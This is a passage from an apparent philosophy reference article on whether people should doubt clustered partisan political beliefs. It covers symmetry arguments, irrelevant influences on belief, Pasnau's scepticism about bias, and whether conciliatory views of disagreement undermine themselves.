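Joshi answers that the principle doesn't determine which policies to support. Someone who accepts it might oppose a higher minimum wage because it could put unskilled workers out of work, and oppose affirmative action because it could harm the students it is meant to help. They might also want the United States to favour immigrants from Ethiopia over those from Mexico, because Ethiopia is much poorer. These policies raise separate factual questions, and economists disagree about the minimum wage.

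A preference for small government doesn't unite conservative views either, since many conservatives want to spend more on border security. Hedden adds that banning abortion is a considerable intrusion into private life.

Joshi concedes more about religion, because a particular religious outlook could explain someone's views on both abortion and same-sex marriage. A secular liberal could then trace conservative mistakes on both issues to one source, and a religious conservative could do the same with liberal mistakes. Ann could also look for principles behind the other seven issues. But if she ends up with five unrelated principles, she has to explain why Ben's side is wrong about all five. Finding principles makes the problem smaller, though only a single principle covering all the issues would remove it.

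Joshi thinks the most promising reply appeals to a difference in moral psychology. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people's moral judgments draw on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In his surveys, liberals respond mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives respond to all five. A liberal could argue that loyalty, authority and sanctity distort moral judgment. If so, conservatives would still be right about much of morality, because they also care about suffering and fairness, but they would tend to be wrong where the two sides disagree. A conservative could argue instead that liberals miss three kinds of moral truth.

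Joshi doubts that the surveys measure the foundations fairly. When conservatives agree that chastity is an important virtue, their answer counts as evidence of a stronger sense of sanctity. But liberals may have a sense of sanctity about other things, such as the environment or wasting food. And even if Haidt is right about the difference, Ann still has to show that her foundations are the better guide. Joshi leaves open whether anyone could show this.

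The reply also works better for moral questions than for factual ones. A strong sense of loyalty might lead someone to favour strict border control, but it has no bearing on whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Loyalty could still bias a person's answer to that question, but then Ann would need evidence that it biases Ben's side more than hers.

Other psychological differences are even harder to use. Some researchers think conservatives pay more attention to threats, but whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the world is, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Joshi says that even if one side were more intelligent, this would at best explain why the other side was unreliable, not why it was anti-reliable. On disputed issues, though, a big enough difference in reliability could have the same effect as anti-reliability, as happened in the quiz.

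### Does one side listen to experts?

A liberal might say that conservatives are wrong because they distrust scientists and universities. If experts are reliable on many topics, people who ignore them could be wrong on all those topics. Joshi replies that conservatives don't reject expertise in general. He thinks they often agree with economists about economic policy more than people on the left do, and he notes that more liberals than conservatives regard astrology as scientific. He also warns that researchers in politically charged fields may share a bias if nearly all have the same politics.

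This answers the claim that one party listens to experts on everything, but experts can still be a good symmetry breaker on a single issue. Ben can be confident that humans are warming the planet because of the scientific reports, whatever conservatives think of economists. That doesn't make him right about abortion, or even about a carbon tax, whose merits also depend on costs and on how other countries respond.

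### Can a party be a good guide?

Nobody has time to study nine issues properly, so Ann might reasonably rely on people she trusts. In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard discusses several philosophers who defend relying on one's own party. Their main argument is that people in the same party share values, so a well-informed member can work out which policy serves those values. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) adds that such trust needn't be mere loyalty, since people who want true beliefs may think that members of their own party know relevant facts and have the right aims. The paper attributes the clustering of orthogonal views mainly to people taking their opinions from political leaders.

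Woodard objects that people often get their values from their party, rather than choosing a party that fits their values. In one study of people whose opinion on an issue no longer matched their party's, they changed their opinion in 53 percent of cases and their party in only 28 percent. In another, Democrats tended to prefer the more conservative of two policies when researchers told them their party supported it, although they chose the more liberal one without party labels. Republicans did the reverse. If a party label can lead people away from their own values, it is a poor guide even by those values.

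Joshi grants that a party could be an "oracle" that its members may properly trust. But Ann would still have to explain why the other party is so often wrong. She might say that powerful interests assembled Ben's party from unrelated causes to win votes, but her own party also has to win elections, so the same explanation applies to it. She might respond by repeating her arguments on each issue. Joshi compares this to a father who thinks his two-year-old is the cutest in the world and says, "But just look at my two-year-old." Many parents think the same of their own children, and the father has no reason to think he is a better judge than they are.

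Shared values may explain some disagreements without making anyone anti-reliable. Piovarchy imagines a left-leaning Australian who knows little about American judges but expects anyone Donald Trump nominates to the Supreme Court to be a bad choice. Trump seems anti-reliable from the Australian's point of view, but he may be very good at picking judges who will rule the way *he* wants. Ben could likewise be good at finding policies that serve his values. Ann would then only have to explain why his values are wrong. But appealing to values doesn't help her with factual disagreements, such as whether concealed carry reduces crime.

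### Could clustering be a good sign?

Hedden argues that finding oneself in a cluster should make one *more* confident of being right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and are right more often than not on every question. Their mistakes are independent of each other. Everyone else picks one of several opinion leaders at random and adopts all of that leader's answers.

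Suppose a million people think for themselves about nine issues, and each person has an 80% chance of being right on each issue. About 134,000 of them will be right about everything. For each issue, about 34,000 will be wrong about that issue alone. On average, fewer than one person will be wrong about everything. So the independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and any other cluster comes from people following a leader.

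If Ann learns that she is at the centre of one of two clusters, she can conclude that she has either found the truth or copied someone else. With no evidence about which, her chance of being right about everything rises from 13 percent to about 50. But her credence in each disputed view should fall from 80 percent to 50. In this model her disputed views are either all true or all false, so the probability that all of them are true is the same as the probability that any particular one is.

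Hedden disagrees with Joshi about what clustering implies for a person's views as a whole, but he accepts that without a symmetry breaker, Ann should be no more confident of a disputed view than of its opposite. He allows that first-order evidence could break the symmetry. In his model, introspection could too, if Ann finds that she thought for herself, but the blind spot experiments suggest that introspection would be weak evidence of this.

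How much the members of a cluster differ from each other may also be a clue to whether they think independently. Independent thinkers will often disagree with the majority on an issue or two, while followers will match their leader exactly. Some dissent within a party might therefore be a better sign than complete agreement. Hedden notes that this difference depends on details of the model, and it would shrink if people followed their leaders on only some questions.

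The model also leaves out shared bias, which is central to the symmetry argument. Suppose the independent thinkers are still right 80 percent of the time on eight issues, but a shared bias makes them right only 40 percent of the time on guns. About 10 percent of them will then be right about everything except guns, while about 7 percent will be right about everything. The largest cluster will therefore be wrong about guns, even though its members formed their views independently.

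Hedden doesn't claim that either American party is right about everything. There are surely other clusters of opinion, and the one around the truth may be small and hard to notice. He also mentions Daniel Greco's suggestion that the parties' changes of position over time may be a reason to doubt that either consists of independent thinkers who have found the truth. The shift on abortion since 1988 supports Greco's suggestion.

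### Why this isn't ordinary peer disagreement

Joshi doesn't assume that Ann and Ben are equally able or have the same evidence. He thinks people on the two sides usually follow different news and have different friends, so each side may be responding reasonably to what it has seen. He also agrees with Elga that Ann might not count Ben as a peer, just as Elga's Ann didn't count Beth as a peer about abortion. But Ann still has to explain, without undermining her own views, why views on unrelated issues form two opposing clusters.

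He illustrates this kind of higher-order evidence with an example adapted from Vavova. Participants in an experiment read statistics about whether pet therapy works. The researchers then reveal that they primed some participants beforehand, and that most of those came to believe it works while most of the others didn't. A participant who now believes the therapy works, and doesn't know whether the researchers primed her, should become less confident. The fact that the statistics looked convincing to her wouldn't justify staying as confident as before. She doesn't need to compare her ability with anyone else's, because the pattern of beliefs in the group suggests that something other than the statistics affected what participants believed.

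The challenge gets weaker as a person's views move away from a party's package. Someone with five typically liberal views and four typically conservative ones doesn't have to think that either side is nearly always wrong. Her views may still be irrational, like those of Joshi's character Bill, who forms his mixture of opinions by reading tea leaves.

Joshi also exempts libertarians, Marxists and others whose views might plausibly follow from one core principle. If a libertarian is 80 percent confident in her principle and it settles all nine issues, she can be about 80 percent confident in the whole set. She can also explain why her opponents are wrong so often, since they reject the principle. But all nine of her views depend on it. She still has to consider whether the people who reject it have better reasons, and whether she accepts it only because a charismatic speaker won her over.

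## Does the argument lead to doubt about everything?

Like her nine political views, Ann's religion, her ideas about raising children and her belief that slavery is wrong may come from the people around her. People can reason toward welcome conclusions about God or morality as easily as about guns. So if people should be less confident in their political beliefs just because a bias is common and they have no good reason to think they are exempt, it seems they should be less confident in most of their other beliefs too. The same argument may even give Ann reason to doubt her own reasoning, since she can only check it by using it.

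According to the over-generalisation objection, an argument that leads to such wide doubt probably contains a mistake. Nearly everyone is surer that slavery is wrong than that the premises about bias are true. If the two conflict, it seems more reasonable to give up a premise.

Some philosophers accept much of the wider doubt. Machuca argues that someone who disagrees with others about countless controversial matters should seriously doubt her views on them. Otherwise she has to believe that she is usually right and her opponents are wrong astonishingly often. He favours suspending judgment in moral and religious disputes too. But his argument doesn't obviously extend to slavery, since hardly anyone now defends it.

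### "You only believe that because you grew up there"

People often make the same objection to each other's beliefs by pointing to upbringing or schooling. G. A. Cohen raised it against himself after noticing that he shared a philosophical view with other Oxford graduates. He had chosen Oxford over Harvard in 1961 mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. That preference gave him no reason to think the view was true, which disturbed him.

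*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) gives a political example. Fred's parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred learns that if they had settled in the conservative one, he would have reached quite different political views on essentially the same evidence.

Explaining a belief doesn't always discredit it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains his belief and is also a good reason for it. By contrast, the coin toss helps explain Fred's politics but gives him no reason to think they are correct.

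In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as something that has influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences affect practically everything people believe, so they can't always make a belief irrational. But people can't always ignore them either. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis isn't evidence about Maine's capital.

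White suspects that worries of this kind are really worries about disagreement. On this view, Cohen would have had no reason for concern if nobody at Harvard had disagreed with him or been likely to. Vavova replies that a dictator could brainwash a whole population, and a citizen who found out would have reason to doubt her beliefs even though nobody disagreed with her. People who discovered a bias that everyone shares would also have reason to doubt the beliefs it affected.

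### Breaking one's own standards

Elga thinks what Fred should do depends on how the neighbourhood influenced him. Suppose people in both neighbourhoods have the same standards of good reasoning but apply them less strictly to their neighbours' arguments. Fred should then become less confident, because he has evidence that he has failed to meet his own standards, much as a pilot does when she learns that thin air may have affected her calculations.

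Suppose the two neighbourhoods teach different standards, and everyone applies theirs perfectly. Elga thinks the coin toss then gives Fred no special reason for doubt. Fred may still worry that at least one set of standards is wrong and that he has no independent reason to think it isn't his. But Elga considers this no worse than a general sceptical problem. A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still unjustified, and nobody has independent proof that their own coherent beliefs are justified.

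The experiments on political reasoning mostly suggest that people break their own standards of reasoning. Taber and Lodge's participants, for example, were less critical of arguments for their own side, and few people would defend reasoning that way. So even on Elga's view, Ann has reason to be less confident about concealed carry. She would have less reason for doubt if her upbringing had affected only how much she values liberty compared with safety.

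Elga supports his view with the example of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a brain treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive or one that makes them seem less so. They show her a video of the toss and an old newspaper report of it. Whatever she concludes about God, she should think the coin toss helped decide her opinion. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that a coin toss helped decide it, no reasonable person could ever learn this about their own opinion, which Elga finds absurd. He concludes that a person can sometimes reasonably keep such an opinion and say "I got lucky".

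But Elga has to suppose that the treatment also controls how Jill responds to learning about it. A political upbringing rarely has that much control. Fred can hear about the coin toss, accept that it happened and become less sure of his politics.

### Possible mistakes and probable ones

Vavova's answer starts from the pet therapy study described earlier, in which the researchers primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way. A participant who doesn't know which half she was in has evidence of a 50 percent chance that she was primed, so she can't reasonably dismiss the problem by saying, "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" The experimenter can reasonably say this, because although someone might have primed the experimenter too, the experimenter has no evidence of it.

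The same distinction applies to an old sceptical problem. Suppose a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, with computers producing all your experiences. Her remark doesn't make this more likely. If she instead tells you that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you have a new and much better reason to worry.

Vavova uses this distinction to choose between two principles, which extend her two rules about opponents to any evidence of error:

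- *Good Independent Reason Principle*: to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about a claim, they must revise their confidence in it accordingly, as far as they can.
- *No Independent Reason Principle*: to the extent that people lack good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken about such matters, they must revise their confidence.

An independent reason can't rely on the reasoning in dispute, as under Christensen's independence principle. "Mistaken" means having a false belief or being irrational, unreliable or overconfident.

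Vavova accepts the Good Independent Reason Principle but rejects the other principle because it leads to general scepticism, as the stricter rule about opponents does. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that a person who has to support every reason with another must go on forever, argue in a circle or stop at something she merely assumes. Nobody can meet this demand about all their beliefs at once, so Ann learns nothing about guns in particular from failing to meet it.

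People also need something to judge by. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the philosophical view he acquired at Oxford. If he sets that view aside, he has nothing left with which to assess whether Oxford misled him. The No Independent Reason Principle requires him to give up his view because he can't make this assessment, but the Good Independent Reason Principle does not require this.

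The real Cohen had plenty of other beliefs, including that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. Yet students at one of them had apparently tended to get the question wrong. Vavova thinks this gave him a good reason to become less confident. It would have been different if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was boring. He could then have suspected Harvard students of being more easily led, without assuming anything about who was right.

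Her principle therefore changes the third premise of the symmetry argument. The premise is only that Ann has no good reason to think herself exempt from bias, which sounds like the No Independent Reason Principle. But the argument also depends on the second premise, that the bias is common. If there is good evidence that the bias is common on the kind of question in dispute, Ann has a positive reason to think she may be mistaken. Without such evidence, her lack of proof that she is unbiased shouldn't worry her.

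### Five beliefs

The table applies the Good Independent Reason Principle to five beliefs.

| Belief | Independent reason to think it mistaken | What is left to judge by | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet therapy works (held by someone who learns that researchers primed her to think so) | Strong: the priming would have produced the belief whatever the data showed | Almost everything else she knows | Returns to what it was before the study |
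| Concealed carry reduces crime (Ann's view, and her party's) | Considerable, but hard to measure: experiments show partisan bias, and people copy their parties | Research on bias and agreed standards for crime studies | Falls by an uncertain amount |
| Slavery is wrong | Very little | Other moral beliefs, and facts about who defended slavery | Little or no change |
| The Earth is round | None of any weight | The success of pilots and sailors who rely on it | No change |
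| 1 + 1 = 2 | None | Very little, because counting and probability depend on it | No change |

The more likely it is that the researchers primed the participant, the less confident she should be in her conclusion. Suppose she had no opinion about pet therapy before the study, and that people who aren't primed read such data correctly 80 percent of the time. Her confidence that the therapy works should be 66 percent if there is a 30 percent chance that the researchers primed her to think it does, 60 percent if the chance is 50 percent, and 55 percent if it is 70 percent. If she knows they primed her, her confidence should be 50 percent.

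Ann's belief about concealed carry is like the participant's, except that nobody can tell her how likely it is that bias determined her answer. She can still recognise the risk without first deciding whether concealed carry works.

The case of slavery is harder. Ann would probably have accepted slavery if she had grown up in a slaveholding family in 1850, so her belief that it is wrong reflects an irrelevant influence. But this doesn't show that her upbringing, rather than a slaveholder's, is the misleading one. Slaveholders lived off the labour of people whose objections they could ignore, so even someone with no opinion about slavery would have reason to distrust their judgment of it. Ann has no comparable stake in thinking that slavery is wrong. The symmetry argument would therefore have given a slaveholder much more reason for doubt than it gives her.

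Agreement also supports Ann's belief that slavery is wrong. According to *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism*, only people who treat moral disagreement as a threat to their beliefs can use moral agreement to support them. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about abortion and guns agree about slavery, so party loyalty can't explain her belief. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be, because most of them grew up in societies that condemn slavery, but it is still some evidence.

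A belief can pass this test and still be false. In a society where nobody had ever questioned slavery, a person who owned no slaves might have had little independent reason to doubt that it was acceptable. The principle covers how people should respond to evidence that they are mistaken, so it doesn't help when they have no such evidence.

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, considers a more sweeping argument for doubt about morality, that evolution shaped people's moral attitudes and there is no reason to think it would lead them to moral truths. If Ann keeps some moral beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, she can use them to ask whether evolution pushed people toward or away from the truth. If she must set aside every moral belief, she can't tell which attitudes would be mistakes. She then has no proof that her moral beliefs are reliable, but on Vavova's principle this alone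 doesn't require her to revise them.

The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is safe partly because people don't make mistakes about it. They do make mistakes about long multiplications, but they can check those with a calculator. Suppose a doctor tells Ann that she has taken a drug that makes false sums look obviously true. She might have some reason to distrust even 1 + 1 = 2, but to work out how much, she would need to count and estimate chances. She may therefore be unable to revise her confidence properly. Vavova's principle asks people to revise their confidence only as far as they can because of cases like this.

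So the symmetry argument is strongest when a known bias could easily have produced a belief whether or not it was true, and the believer can recognise this without relying on the belief. Many political beliefs meet both conditions, as do some others. If children usually adopt their parents' religion, whichever it is, a religious believer has a reason for doubt much like Cohen's. Its strength depends on whether she has independent grounds for thinking her upbringing was a better guide than other people's. Many philosophical beliefs are in a similar position, perhaps including beliefs about how to respond to disagreement.

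Doubting a belief doesn't have to mean giving it up. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives someone cause for worry but doesn't justify abandoning the belief.

### Does the test protect closed minds?

Vavova's principle may seem to favor people with closed systems of belief. The more of Ann's beliefs are in question, the less she has left to judge by, and the less the principle requires of her. If a cult member's beliefs all rest on the leader's word, like an upside-down pyramid, he would have nothing left to judge by once that word was in question. The principle would then require less of him than of someone who has made one questionable judgment about crime statistics, which seems perverse.

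Vavova can reply that the principle doesn't settle whether such a person is justified, and explicitly denies that it settles whether people should worry about being wrong about everything. The cult member's beliefs may be unreasonable because the leader's word was never good evidence for them. But this reply leaves the hardest cases to some other theory, and it won't satisfy a critic who wanted an argument that would persuade the cult member.

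Real people's beliefs rarely form an upside-down pyramid, though. The cult member probably thinks *other* cults deceive their members, and knows how they do it. He can notice that his own leader also forbids contact with former members, so he has an independent reason for doubt even though he seldom thinks about it.

Political opponents have far more to judge by. It may not seem so during a *deep disagreement*. *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts* (Björkholm 2025) describes this as a dispute in which each attempt at a settlement reveals new disagreements that come from people's underlying commitments, and mentions abortion and vaccination as examples. Elga argued that two people who disagree this widely about abortion and related questions may be unable to compare their reliability. But Ann doesn't need to compare herself with anyone to learn that people often judge evidence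 by whether it suits them. A deep disagreement can therefore make an opponent's opinion a weaker reason for doubt without doing much to weaken the doubt that comes from a shared bias.

This answer depends on which beliefs people have to set aside. Someone who thinks psychologists are politically biased may refuse to count their experiments as independent evidence, and there is no general rule for when she is entitled to do so. Vavova admits that her principle needs a fuller account of independence. But a partisan who rejects the research has usually noticed the bias it describes in her opponents, so she already has some evidence that it is common.

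### Pasnau's case for a wider scepticism

Pasnau (2020), in *Bias and interpersonal skepticism*, is less optimistic about what people can do once they know they may be biased. He starts from the philosopher Jennifer Saul's argument that hidden biases about race, gender and other social groups are so common that people shouldn't trust themselves as inquirers. Psychologists dispute how strong these biases are. Pasnau finds Saul's claims persuasive, but his own argument depends only on a well-founded fear that the biases are widespread. It begins with close judgments about other people, such as which of two applicants is better.

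Pasnau's doubts, like Vavova's, concern probable mistakes rather than brains in vats. They leave Ann with two hard choices. One is whether to believe her judgments at all. A professor can rank applicants for a graduate programme as fairly as possible without believing that the ranking is correct. But when an admitted student is unhappy about a grade a year later, the professor can't comfortably say that the grade was a bit random. Teachers, friends and colleagues need to believe in each other, and Pasnau thinks partial confidence isn't enough for that.

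The other choice is whether to correct for the bias. Pasnau discusses an example from Daniel Kelly and Erica Roedder. A white professor thinks a Black student's essay deserves 89 out of 100 and knows that racial bias may have lowered his estimate. He could raise the grade to 90 or 91, much as people correct for an optical illusion that makes a circle look too small. But people can measure a circle, while the professor has no way to know how many points to add, and he may already have added some without noticing.

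Pasnau also points out that the evidence of bias is statistical, while the professor's reasons for giving an 89 concern this particular essay. People often hesitate to rely on statistics alone. If only 10 percent of the people at a concert bought tickets, a court probably wouldn't convict someone of sneaking in just because he was there, though it might rely on a witness who was right 90 percent of the time. In Pasnau's view, the case for moving toward a peer's opinion also relies on statistics alone. It rests on the fact that neither person is right more often, and it doesn't identify a flaw in one's own arguments.

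Like Kelly, Pasnau thinks small biases can grow. He imagines a department deciding whether to hire a man. One colleague, Marie, raises concerns about the man's past conduct toward women, and another, Tony, vouches for him. Adam, who wants to be fair, finds Tony much more convincing. But what Adam finds convincing depends on whom he has believed throughout his life, and a slight bias in each of those judgments would have affected the next. Gathering more evidence may not help him if he judges it the same way.

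A small bias in weighing evidence can add up to a large error. Suppose Ann reads equal numbers of equally strong reports for and against the claim that concealed carry reduces crime. Each favourable report should multiply her odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each unfavourable one should divide them by 1.5. She treats the favourable reports correctly but divides by only 1.4 for the others. If she starts at 50 percent confidence, she will be at 67 percent after ten reports of each kind and 94 percent after forty, while an unbiased reader would still be at 50 percent.

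Pasnau also describes a harm that a general call for humility could make worse. After years of people doubting her word, Marie may have learned to doubt herself too much. She thinks she should be more confident, but she can't tell by how much, or whether this particular accusation deserves it. If bias has made someone underconfident, correcting for it means raising her confidence. The symmetry argument's conclusion fits people like Ann, whose bias favours the view they hold.

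### How far does Pasnau's scepticism reach?

Pasnau's argument is compatible with much of Vavova's. She explains when people have reason to think they are mistaken, and he explains why they may not know what to do about it. But she thinks people can often recognise and correct their errors, and he is much less sure of this.

Some of the difficulty comes from expecting too precise an answer. Suppose the professor thinks his bias has cost the student 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points and considers each equally likely. Pasnau is right that the professor shouldn't believe the essay deserves exactly 91, since the chance of that is only 20 percent. But he can be 80 percent confident that it deserves at least 90. Not knowing the size of his bias makes his conclusions less precise without making them all equally doubtful.

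Pasnau rejects this use of degrees of confidence because good relationships require people to believe in each other fully. That may be true of teachers and students, but Ann has no similar obligation to believe fully in a claim about concealed carry. Pasnau notes that political beliefs connect people to their friends and families, so lowering her confidence could weaken those connections. That is a practical reason to keep a belief, but it doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

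The problem about statistics also seems less serious in Ann's case. Convicting a concertgoer on statistics alone may wrong him, but Ann wrongs nobody by becoming less sure about a gun law. Pasnau himself accepts that statistics about eyewitnesses should make people less confident in eyewitness testimony. Ann can likewise let statistics about bias make her less confident in her own reading of the crime studies.

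His point about growing bias is harder to answer, because it threatens the beliefs Ann would use to check herself. If she has trusted the wrong sources for thirty years, her idea of a neutral source may be wrong too. Still, the damage should be uneven, because a bias about guns has had far more opportunities to affect which crime researchers she trusts than to affect her beliefs about arithmetic or the shape of the Earth. Psychologists also disagree about how much such biases accumulate.

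Pasnau recommends "a healthy degree of skepticism" for now, but he doesn't claim that scepticism is inevitable. He expects people's mistakes about each other to be matters of degree.

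## Does the argument undermine itself?

An argument is self-undermining if accepting its conclusion gives someone a reason to doubt its premises or reasoning. Ann could object that the symmetry argument does this. Philosophers disagree about how people should respond to disagreement, and the psychologists who study bias are as human as everyone else. If disagreement and bias are reasons for doubt, they seem to be reasons to doubt the argument too.

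The objection combines two charges. The first applies to conciliatory views, according to which people should lower their confidence when equally reliable people disagree with them. Many able philosophers reject these views, so anyone who accepts one seems required to lower their confidence in it. The second is that if bias corrupts people's reasoning, it may also have corrupted the research that revealed the bias.

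### A rule that counts against itself

Weatherson uses a story about two baseball fans to argue that conciliatory views undermine themselves. Apollo and Telemachus have heard the same rumours about whether an injured player will play tonight. Apollo has a credence of 0.7 that he will, which is what the rumours support, and Telemachus has 0.3. Apollo has just accepted the equal weight view, so he changes his credence to 0.5. Then their friend Tom argues that a person who has judged the evidence correctly needn't change his credence, and Telemachus agrees. Apollo thinks Tom and Telemachus are as good at philosophy as he and the friend who taught him the equal weight view. By that view, his credence in the view itself should now be 0.5.

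If Apollo is only half convinced of the equal weight view, he seems to have little reason to follow it completely. If two experts gave him probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and he trusted them equally, he would settle on 0.6. But the equal weight view requires 0.5. It seems to require him to hold a particular credence about the player and also to doubt the view enough to make that credence unreasonable.

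Apollo can't easily avoid the problem by settling on 0.6. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view gets much of its appeal from cases where meeting halfway seems right, and 0.6 isn't halfway. Opponents of the view will also reject each compromise Apollo makes about it. If he splits the difference with them every time, his credence in the view will fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and on toward zero.

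Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, discusses a calculation by Matt Weiner in which credence in the equal weight view settles above zero instead. Suppose Apollo is certain of the equal weight view and meets someone equally certain of a steadfast view. According to the equal weight view, his credence in it should drop to 0.5, while according to the steadfast view it should stay at 1. If he weights these two values by his confidence in the corresponding views, his new credence x in the equal weight view must satisfy x = 0.5x + 1(1 − x), which gives two thirds. It doesn't fall to zero, because he counts his opponent's disagreement only once.

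A stable number isn't necessarily a reasonable one, though. Christensen notes that the weighting works backwards. The more likely Apollo thinks the equal weight view is, the more the calculation lowers his confidence in it. And the more likely he thinks the steadfast view is, the more the calculation raises his confidence that it is false.

The conflict also depends on the principle that doubts about a rule should affect how closely one follows it. Without that principle, Apollo could stay at 0.5 about both the player and the equal weight view, and he would be following the view perfectly. Littlejohn (2020) is sympathetic to something like this, suggesting that if a conciliatory view is right, it might be right to stay conciliatory however objectionable that seems. But people who hold conciliatory views can't easily drop the principle. They think Apollo should lower his confidence about the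 player because he has reason to doubt his reasoning, and it would be strange if such doubts mattered only there.

Even if the equal weight view undermines itself, it may still be true. Lamb (2013), in *Saving the Equal Weight View from Itself*, distinguishes a false view from one that nobody can currently accept with good reason. A true claim about a disputed historical event can also be one that nobody can currently accept with good reason, if the surviving evidence happens to be misleading.

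### Exempting the rule

Elga (2010) thinks the problem is worse than Lamb suggests. If a method ever recommends switching to a rival, then in that situation it recommends both its own advice and the rival's conflicting advice. Such a method would be inconsistent even if every philosopher accepted it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga concludes that fully conciliatory views "stand refuted", and replaces them with a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground when they disagree about most subjects, but not when they disagree about how to respond to disagreement.

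This exemption looks like special pleading. Elga replies with the example of a consumer magazine that rates toasters, cars and consumer magazines, and ranks itself first every year. The magazine can't consistently recommend both its own toaster ratings and a rival magazine with the opposite ratings, so it has to rank itself first. Likewise, a fundamental rule for forming beliefs can't consistently recommend a rival rule that conflicts with it. An opinion about gun laws isn't a rule of this kind, so Ann can't claim the exemption for her politics.

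A rule has to endorse itself to be consistent, but that is no reason to think it is the right rule. Christensen objects that anyone who follows Elga's proposal must be completely certain of a subtle philosophical view that many of the best philosophers reject. Followers of the proposal reached that view by the same fallible kind of reasoning they use in the rest of philosophy, where the proposal asks them to be modest.

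Weatherson thinks the exemption protects the wrong beliefs. Suppose everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says there are four pieces of fruit and another says five, while two onlookers disagree about how the first two should respond. On Elga's proposal, the person who correctly says four should become less confident, while an onlooker with a complicated theory of disagreement should remain just as confident.

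John Pittard defends the exemption differently, in a view he calls resolute conciliationism. According to Blessenohl's *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Pittard argues that people conciliate to show deference to the other person, and that this motive applies only to ordinary disagreements. Apollo's situation suggests why. If he lowers his confidence in the equal weight view, he moves toward Tom's conclusion, but by following a rule that Tom rejects. If he stays confident, he responds to disagreement as Tom thinks people should, but he rejects Tom's conclusion. Neither response defers to Tom in every way, so staying confident is not especially disrespectful to him.

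Exempting the equal weight view from its own advice works only if conciliation is about deference. If Apollo conciliates because he may have made a mistake, he could be mistaken about the equal weight view as easily as about baseball. Blessenohl argues that neither Elga nor Pittard shows that the exemption isn't arbitrary.

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, tries to defend the equal weight view without exempting it from its own rule. He thinks people sometimes "just see" that something is true, without relying on a calculation or a report from their senses. If a neuroscientist linked the brain of someone in excruciating pain to that of an equally reliable observer, and the observer reported feeling nothing, the person in pain needn't doubt that they were in pain. Bogardus holds that on reflection people can also just see that the equal weight view is true. In his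 view, those who don't see it aren't peers on this question, so their disagreement doesn't count against the equal weight view.

This reply is hard to limit to the equal weight view. Philosophers who have spent years on the subject don't find that view obvious, and some presumably find it obviously false. Bogardus grants that obviousness comes in degrees and that his view is less obvious than the absurdity of one diner's share exceeding the whole restaurant bill. But if that lesser degree of obviousness is enough to dismiss well-informed critics, a partisan who finds her politics obvious could dismiss her critics too.

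### Keeping the rule and the doubt

Christensen's own answer is to accept the conflict. He thinks good reasoning answers to several ideals, including these:

- People should take seriously any evidence that they have made a mistake.
- People's confidence in a claim should fit their beliefs about how strongly the evidence supports it.

Someone with good evidence against a correct rule of modesty may be unable to both follow the rule and respect the evidence. Christensen thinks this conflict doesn't make either ideal false, and compares it to other cases in which people can't meet every ideal at once. If an expert wrongly tells a logician that her valid proof contains a mistake, she should lose some confidence in the theorem, although logic guarantees that it is true.

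Christensen's answer makes the theory messier. The most reasonable credences will sometimes break the rules of probability, and he doubts that there is any tidy formula for balancing the ideals. He also acknowledges the worry that anyone caught in an inconsistency could use his answer as a "get out of jail free" card.

His best argument for accepting that consequence is that the charge of self-defeat applies to far more than the equal weight view. Suppose someone thinks about a complex question for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them smarter, have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite answer. Surely she should become less confident. But if enough clever people rejected this principle, it would face the same charge. The same is true of the principle that a doctor should doubt her diagnosis when she learns that she is badly short of sleep and on a drug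 that distorts judgment. An objection that rules out both principles probably contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it.

J. Dixon argued in 2024 that any defence of a conciliatory view will rely on something that peers dispute, so the view undermines its own defence. Justin replies without appealing to an exemption or a conflict of ideals. He points out that Dixon's objection works best against a rule to suspend belief whenever peers disagree. A rule about degrees of confidence can survive some dissent. If eight philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in such a rule and two have 0.1, they can all adopt the average, 0.66, and still think the rule more likely right than wrong.

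This makes confidence in the rule depend on how many philosophers take each side. With five on each, the average would be 0.45. Justin claims only that a favourable distribution is possible, and he doesn't endorse averaging.

The symmetry argument requires something much weaker than the equal weight view, but some philosophers reject even the assumption behind step 5, so Ann should have some doubt about it. Considering bias took her credence about concealed carry from 0.9 to 0.75. If she is 80 percent confident that she ought to make this correction, weighting the two credences accordingly gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78, which restores three of the fifteen points she lost. The weighting doesn't work backwards as it did for Apollo, because her claim is about guns and not about the rule she is using.

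### Can biased researchers discover bias?

In *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, Mugg and Khalidi (2021) describe a paradox about research on bias. Suppose a team's experiments are the only evidence for a certain bias, and the team had to use the kind of reasoning the bias distorts. If the bias exists, the team was probably subject to it, so the experiments are poor evidence. But anyone who rejects the experiments for that reason has admitted that the bias exists.

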